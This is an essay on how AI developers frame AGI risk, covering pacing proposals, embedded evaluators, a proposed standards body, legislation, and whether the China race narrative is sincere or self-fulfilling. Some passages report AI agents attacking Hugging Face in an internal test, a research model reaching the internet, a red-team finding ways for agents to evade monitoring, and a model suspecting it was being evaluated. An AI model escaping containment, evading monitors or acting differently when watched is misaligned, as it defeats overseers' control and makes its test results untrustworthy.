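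Competition among AI companies offers protection against a coup, and distributing AI widely would extend that protection because nobody could gain power through exclusive access. It would also help banks defend themselves against hackers, and citizens against officials.

Equal access could still be very dangerous where attack is easier than defence, as it may be with engineered diseases, because far more people could attack. Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, and Meta presumably would not want to give everyone that ability.

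Equal access to a model does not mean equal power. Meta's services have about 3.6 billion daily users, according to Wealth Professional's *Zuckerberg's AI vision collides with Meta's $135bn spending reality*. If Meta kept a tenth of its computing power for itself and divided the rest equally among them, it would still have 400 million times as much as any one user. The users would have more in total, but to use it as a group they would have to act together, on computers that Meta owns.

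Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would distribute more control. No company or government could then switch off every copy, even if the model turned out to be dangerous. In 2024 Zuckerberg strongly supported publishing weights, but in his 2025 letter he said Meta would have to be careful about what it released, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Offering AI as a service is safer than publishing the weights, but the company that runs the service keeps much of the power that Zuckerberg wants to spread.

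Critics doubt Zuckerberg's motives. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls his essay a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy. In January, Meta expected to invest between $115 billion and $135 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counts 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay but no mention of advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Zuckerberg may still be right about concentrated power, but because Meta would profit from giving everyone an AI assistant, he has less reason to consider an assistant's influence over its users a danger.

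OpenAI faces the same conflict between wide access and safety. Altman accepts that the company may sometimes have to limit people's freedom to use AI to better protect society. He would then have to decide who could keep using the most capable models, and those people would hold power that others lacked.

### Microsoft, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, has long expected economic instability. *DeepMind cofounder warns governments seriously need to find solutions* (Hetzner, 2023) reported his suggestion that governments might need a universal basic income for people who lost their jobs to AI. At Microsoft he has proposed "humanist superintelligence", very capable AI that works on particular problems under human control and with limited autonomy. Medical AI that diagnoses disease better than any doctor would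 fit this, but an agent that could run a hospital by itself would not.

In a 2025 interview, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed companies' claims to have achieved AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test would be economic growth of 10 per cent. Suleyman's limits could conflict with the aim of raising growth, because the agents that customers supervise least may save them the most money.

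Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that an AI trained to seek the truth and be as curious as possible would protect humanity because it would find people interesting. This is a weak safeguard, since interest doesn't prevent harm. Scientists, for example, harm mice in experiments because they are interested in them. The company's 2025 risk framework also set a low standard for truthfulness, since it allowed xAI to release a model that was dishonest in almost half the cases on a test of whether AI lies under pressure.

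Safe Superintelligence began with nearly the opposite of OpenAI's approach. Its founders, including Ilya Sutskever, planned to release no product before a safe superintelligence, so that commercial deadlines would not force them to neglect safety. But in November 2025 Sutskever said he now placed more importance on gradual release, because people struggle to imagine powerful AI until they see it. His change of mind is better evidence for gradual release than OpenAI's support for it, since his company had no product to sell.

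The Chinese developer DeepSeek also aims to build AGI, and it publishes the weights of its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that keeping a model secret gives a company only a temporary advantage and that openness helps attract talented staff. DeepSeek therefore distributes AI more completely than Meta proposes to, but mainly for business reasons. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, warned in November 2025 that AI could start causing serious job losses within five to ten years and take over most remaining work within twenty. He thought technology companies should help protect society by warning people which jobs were at risk.

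### Testing what companies promise

A company gives up little by describing a danger, so its warnings are weak evidence of what it will do. A decision that loses it money or lets competitors get ahead would be better evidence, provided the decision makes sense only if the company takes the danger seriously.

| Developer | Expected danger | Chosen remedy | Test of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sudden change, concentrated power, AI that people cannot monitor | Gradual release, wide access, automated safety research | Stops scaling when monitoring fails, even if rivals continue |
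| Anthropic | Misuse, loss of control, autocracies with powerful AI | Careful development, compulsory testing, chip controls | Accepts a delay that costs it the lead |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse now, loss of control later, lost income | Early testing, readable reasoning, income support | Persuades Google to adopt its proposals and help pay for them |
| Meta | Superintelligence in a few hands | A personal AI for everyone | Gives up the power to control users' AI |
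| Microsoft | AI with too much autonomy | Limited systems under human control | Refuses to sell a profitable but uncontrollable agent |
| xAI | AI that does not seek the truth | Curious and truthful AI | Holds back a model that often lies |
| Safe Superintelligence | Commercial pressure on safety | Few or no early products | Stays independent of investors who want quick returns |
| DeepSeek | Widespread job losses | Open models and public warnings | Identifies the jobs that its own models threaten |

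Companies often blame competition when they abandon a promise. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and Manyika justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. When Anthropic weakened its promise to stop, it likewise pointed to what other developers might do.

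These explanations may be honest, but a promise that lapses when rivals speed up cannot slow a race. A company could instead promise to stop if certain rivals also stopped and let outsiders verify that they had. That promise would not put it at a disadvantage, and a rival that refused to make a similar one could no longer blame competition alone for continuing.

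## Slowing down, restricting release and admitting inspectors

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model or paused work on one. Such decisions are better evidence of what a company believes than its essays are, because a company loses sales by withholding a finished model and may lose its lead by pausing training on the next one.

### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, so most of the company's customers could not buy it.

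The restriction did not last long. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic loses fairly little revenue by being cautious in this way, because most customers never ask for help with hacking and can still pay for everything else the model does.

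Two months was also a short head start for defenders. Even by November, few of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed. While the restriction lasted, one company chose who could use an unusually powerful hacking tool, a mild form of the exclusive access that worries people who study AI-enabled coups.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asks companies to improve their models more slowly.

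Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He feared that AI could advance too fast for people to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so he wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had been its own failure.

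Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter asked for one, because researchers could not have done much with the time. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability.

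This explains why safety researchers can use extra time better now than in 2023, but legislators needed it then too. Amodei himself says policy is at least a year behind.

He was also under pressure from his own staff. Days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

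### A plan in three steps

Amodei's remedy is pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting them. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in this order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
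2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and offered the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. Its safety reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. The other two steps depend on the first, since few companies will slow down in return for a promise nobody can check.

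### How rivals and governments responded

Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Altman had already raised the possibility of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company with such a shortage loses less by training more slowly, because it can use some of the chips to serve customers.

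President Trump was unreceptive, telling reporters in Ireland the day after the essay appeared that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). China called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

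Other critics accepted that there was a danger but objected to AI companies managing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and argues that companies should not be left to police themselves.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. So within three weeks of the essay, the American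 government had endorsed something like Amodei's inspections but not his slowdown.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had started slowing down before Amodei's essay. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, with "Critical" the highest. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached that threshold in hacking, and it paused some of the work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

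Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen security, monitoring and alignment research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes how OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and applied to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. By 11 September customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI ran short of chips.

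In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In November the company described a longer list of new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. Staff must also write safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model has to pass one review before employees can use it and another before the public can.

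A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, which cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds. In that time, an agent working at ten to a hundred times human speed could do between six minutes and an hour of human work, so a prompt order would usually stop it soon enough.

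Noticing the problem is harder. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, points out that OpenAI's models had access for months during training to what was in effect a shared message board, and that OpenAI found out only after the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, describes a three-week test in which two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as Astra.

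### Who controls what the evaluators publish

The test of OpenAI's monitoring was temporary, whereas embedded evaluators are supposed to stay. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees embedded access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

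In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. Delay could matter more than redaction, because a warning about a model is most useful before the model's release.

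The extent of a "narrow redaction" will depend on the subject. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. A pacing agreement would have to limit that acceleration, and it is also what a company most wants to hide from competitors. A government regulator could see such evidence in confidence, but rival companies and the public would have to trust the assessors' conclusions.

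The comparison with banking also leaves out a difference in power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR is a non-profit organisation that is at Anthropic by invitation, so it can embarrass the company but cannot force it to stop.

Even an evaluator with full access may struggle to interpret a model's behaviour. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. This is a reason to let evaluators watch training and everyday use inside the company, as Amodei proposes, instead of only giving them a finished model to question.

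### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a different proposal in July. He wanted the United States to lead in creating a standards body for frontier models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a non-profit organisation that regulates American brokers. Those firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

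Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, reports that companies would at first volunteer their models to the proposed body for review 30 days before a general release. The body would test the models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, they could become compulsory. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board, and the industry would supply most of the computers and skilled staff. Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

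He would update the tests every three months at first, and more often later. At the rate METR measured, the length of the tasks models can complete grows by nearly 80 per cent in three months, so a quarterly update is close to the minimum.

A review before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the model that reached the internet in September was a research model. Embedded evaluators could in principle have caught both. But a standards body would apply the same tests to every company, so its results would be easier to compare than reports by assessors who each negotiate their own terms. The two proposals would work better together.

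### Anthropic's speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would let the government block the training or release of a model that passed certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

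Anthropic also announced two delays of its own. It put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

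The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds it absurdly short. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe option is to stop.

Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei said in September would help. The law he proposes would require waits of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Six of those would total 12 to 18 months, roughly what he asked for. Even that total overstates the gain, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

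Neither delay seems to have worried investors. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November at $83 a share, and the shares had briefly fallen below that price. Parekh reports that they rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought that the delays would cost little, or that they made a damaging accident less likely. A six-week delay is still a real concession, because the length of task that models can complete grows by about 30 per cent in that time.

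Amodei thinks other companies adopt gestures like these. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Altman's promise to match the embedded evaluators within a day is better evidence, because anyone can check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's success pushes its rivals towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully.

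### Obstacles to a wider slowdown

Competition law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step, because rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly may be forming an illegal cartel, even if their motive is safety. Amodei has therefore asked the US government for waivers. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid the problem, since the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

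Regulators would also need limits they could measure. A waiting period is comparatively easy to check, because an evaluator can look at records of which model did which work. A limit on the rate of progress is much harder to check, since METR's time horizons have wide margins of error and a company could keep its most capable model out of the tests.

The usual objection to any slowdown is that Chinese developers would catch up. If American companies are six months ahead and their rivals do not slow down, they can delay for a total of six months before losing their lead, which is half the shortest delay that Amodei wants. They may be able to delay for longer, because followers learn partly by training on the leaders' models, so releasing those models later may slow the followers too. Amodei would also keep restricting chip exports to China, which he sees as a way to let American companies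 slow down without being overtaken. But China is unlikely to join an agreement that it sees as a way to keep it behind, and the chip controls give it some reason to see an agreement that way.

As a small start, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help each country learn about dangers that might persuade it to accept limits on AI progress later, though it would not impose any itself.

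No company can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In October the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web, but its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, about seven months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The figures suggest that restricting a model gives defenders months rather than years, although they do not show that Kimi matches Mythos Preview, which may not have been run on the same test.

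So far there is no sign that AI is advancing more slowly. On 9 November Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The model scored 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of Anthropic's previous Opus model or OpenAI's Astra. On 20 November METR estimated that time horizons double every 3.6 months. But models take months to develop, so an appeal made in September could hardly have affected these results. Anthropic will not start training its next model until January, so that model will be a fairer test of the appeal's effect.

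### Making restraint general

Several governments have tried to extend commitments like these to more companies. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

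By 4 December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. This fits Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

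The bills differ in how much they would require before anything goes wrong. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would make a review like the one Hassabis proposed compulsory, but it might still miss accidents during training.

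The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company in OpenAI's position might have to compensate one in Hugging Face's. The act is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that period. If Congress passed the act in December 2026, most of it would take effect in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

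## Whether the belief is self-serving or self-fulfilling

Some critics of the belief that AGI would destabilise the world say that it is false, others that AI companies profess it for gain, and still others that acting on it causes the instability it predicts.

A belief can be true, self-serving or self-fulfilling, and none of these implies another. When a rumour spreads that a bank is about to fail, the bank may be sound or insolvent, and the person who started the rumour may be honestly worried or may have bet against the bank's shares. In any of these cases, the bank may fail if enough depositors rush to withdraw their money. Showing that the person had bet against the shares would not show that the bank was sound.

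### What companies gain from talk of AGI

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It says AGI is so abstract and sounds so important that it takes priority over every other aim. For example, Eric Schmidt dismissed worries about the climate impact of data centres by arguing that AGI has a better chance of solving climate change than people, who are bad at coordinating. According to the institute, people who promised earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how the technology would solve the problem. The institute adds that talk of an unstoppable race gives governments an excuse to neglect the effects of AI already in use, and that nurses or parents who know how a hospital or school works lose influence to technical experts.

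Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why excitement about AGI lasts. Ordinary hype fades when promises about the near future disappoint people. "Deep hype" rests on promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which almost nobody can check now, so money can keep coming in for years. Vagueness about what AGI is, what it would do and how it would make a profit also helps, because each investor can imagine something different. Fear helps sustain the excitement too, because if AGI threatens humanity, the few people who claim to know how to handle it look like guardians. The paper's example is Sam Altman, who warns about AGI and also founded Worldcoin, a venture that offers identity and financial services for a world with advanced AI.

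The sums involved are large. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with the stated aim of funding AGI research. This was the most a private technology start-up had ever raised at once. A few months earlier, President Trump had endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres.

This evidence shows that AI companies benefit greatly from belief in AGI, but a founder can raise money for something and also believe in it. Belsunces Gonçalves worked from public statements and documents, which are a poor guide to what executives privately think. Some of the promises are also easier to check than the theory implies. For example, in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. AI Now's claim that large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made looks much weaker now that AI has solved hundreds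 of open problems in mathematics.

Both critiques treat a company's predictions as promotion, whether it predicts abundance or catastrophe. On that view, only the company's behaviour could count against the charge, since anything it said could be dismissed as selling.

### Two opposite accounts of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it. Some critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger of AI to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $100 million spends half. Others say companies cite competition with China to avoid rules altogether.

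The second version has much better evidence. In 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and three co-authors studied how technology companies use the idea of an "AI race" between the United States and China. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of the co-authors, describes much of what they found. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data.

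Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a measure in line with this belief, a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law.

Companies have also sought government money. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the race brings American companies patronage from their own government and perhaps from others. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI and Palantir, which both pressed for more spending to counter China, won large defence contracts in this period.

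But most of these appeals are about China, and they would work just as well if nobody expected AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, yet the administration wants to win the race, by which it means getting the world to use American technology. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology. The lobbying shows that companies find the race useful, but it is much weaker evidence that those who warn about AGI are insincere.

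Some of the people behind the chip controls had little commercial stake in AI. According to Transformer, they included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Transformer also reports that two of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking received money from a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder. If the controls made the race worse, people who sincerely worried about catastrophe contributed to that outcome.

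### How to tell belief from a sales pitch

Defenders of the companies point out that Turing and Good worried about intelligent machines long before anyone could profit from them. OpenAI wrote in its 2015 founding announcement, seven years before ChatGPT, that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if built or used incorrectly. So the companies did not invent the worry to sell their present products, though they could still exploit it.

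Resignations are better evidence of sincerity, because employees who leave a fast-growing AI company usually give up a lot of money. But they show only that some staff are sincere, and the charge is mainly against executives and investors. Warnings can also lead to rules that are expensive for the companies that issue them. The speed limit that Dario Amodei proposes would burden the leading companies most, though a sceptic could reply that it might also keep them in the lead.

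Decisions that hurt a company's business are better evidence of its sincerity than warnings, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. If a sincere company would issue a public warning 80 per cent of the time and a strategic one 60 per cent, a warning raises the chance that the company is sincere to only 57 per cent. If a sincere company would delay its next model 30 per cent of the time and a strategic one 10 per cent, a delay raises that chance to 75 per cent. By this standard, Anthropic's six-week delay is stronger evidence than any of Amodei's essays, although the rise in the company's share price that day suggests that the delay cost it less than it might have.

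Private statements can help show whether the belief is self-serving, provided the speaker wants nothing from the listener. Transformer recounts a report in *The New Yorker* that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Messages between colleagues, such as those disclosed in lawsuits, would be more informative.

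Another test is to compare what a company tells different audiences, since a company that was exaggerating would make its boldest claims in public. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report was more cautious than the private one about how much AI was speeding up research. This is modest evidence that Anthropic believes what it says about the pace of progress, and weaker evidence that it believes what it says about danger.

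Investments have the same limitation. After publishing his essays on superintelligence, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He stands to lose if AI disappoints, so he probably believes his forecast of rapid progress. But the fund could do well whether the arrival of AGI was calm or catastrophic.

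### How an imaginary race could become real

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Some of those actors may believe the story. His main concern is that governments could make it come true by acting on it.

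The first step is for officials to believe that whoever builds AGI first will win everything. Transformer says this idea became popular in the Biden administration after ChatGPT appeared, as did the expectation that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly. Officials then prioritised slowing China's progress by restricting its access to chips. The Trump administration loosened some of those restrictions, but its AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance.

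Next, the rival has to respond. China has reason to make its own chips if it cannot buy American ones, and its safety advocates may find it harder to be heard. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who wanted guardrails.

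Finally, each side takes less care. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. Alexandr Wang had himself helped spread the fear of falling behind. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying "America Must Win the AI War".

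In a simple version of Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races, a mistaken belief can produce evidence for itself. Suppose that two countries each spend 10 on AGI for their own reasons, plus half of what they think the other is spending. If both know the truth, each spends 20. If the United States overestimates Chinese spending by 20, it ends up spending about 33 and China about 27. American officials who see China's spending rise by a third may conclude that they were right. Spending returns to 20 once the Americans correct their mistake. But if each country adds all of what it thinks the other is spending, rather than half, spending keeps rising without limit.

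He and Heeks reviewed writing about an "AI cold war" and found critics making a similar point about self-reinforcing militarisation. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) likewise warns that the race story is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself.

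One race already exists, however, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, places it in Silicon Valley. Fear helped start this one too. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, which gave OpenAI another competitor. AI Now goes further and says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

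Even a complete account of how the race began would not settle whether AGI would destabilise the world, because that depends on the effects of AGI itself. Millions of people could lose their jobs to AGI even if a single company built it without hurrying.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears, that America should slow down before it builds something uncontrollable but can't unless China does, and China won't. If Chinese officials reason the same way about America, both countries could keep going although each would prefer to stop. The argument therefore needs evidence about what China wants, but many of the people who made it to Thompson admitted they were not experts on China.

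China's published plans do not describe a sprint to superintelligence. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer. The strategy is mostly about spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even this may mean something less ambitious than AGI, since the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI". *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials who want AI used widely at home, where they can monitor and steer it.

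China's actions are better evidence than its plans. The Chinese government has not tried to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably require. Chinese developers also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of the best known, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference partly to limits on what the industry can do and partly to government policy. If the main limit is a shortage of chips, China might stop holding back once the shortage ends.

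Chinese companies have become more ambitious during 2026. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that they were trying to catch up on self-improving AI. By November, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had described recursive self-improvement as a very plain idea. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

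That distinction may offer little protection. A company that automates its research to save money could set off an intelligence explosion without wanting one. On present evidence, the Chinese state is not racing to superintelligence, but some Chinese companies are working on the method most likely to produce it.

In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that after an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Still, a government that sees superintelligence as a threat to everyone has less reason to race than one that sees it only as a prize. Days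 later, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

### What happens if AGI comes late

Investors can create a similar loop. Those who believe in AGI pay for chips, the chips make AI more capable, and better AI attracts more investors. If investors lose faith and spend less, progress towards AGI slows.

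An example with invented numbers shows how much may depend on timing. A company makes $10 billion a year in profit and would make $200 billion a year once it had AGI. Its investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, so each year of delay makes the later profits worth less to them today.

| When investors expect AGI | Value of the company | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | $1,280 billion | – |
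| In 10 years | $830 billion | −35% |
| In 20 years | $380 billion | −70% |
| Never | $100 billion | −92% |

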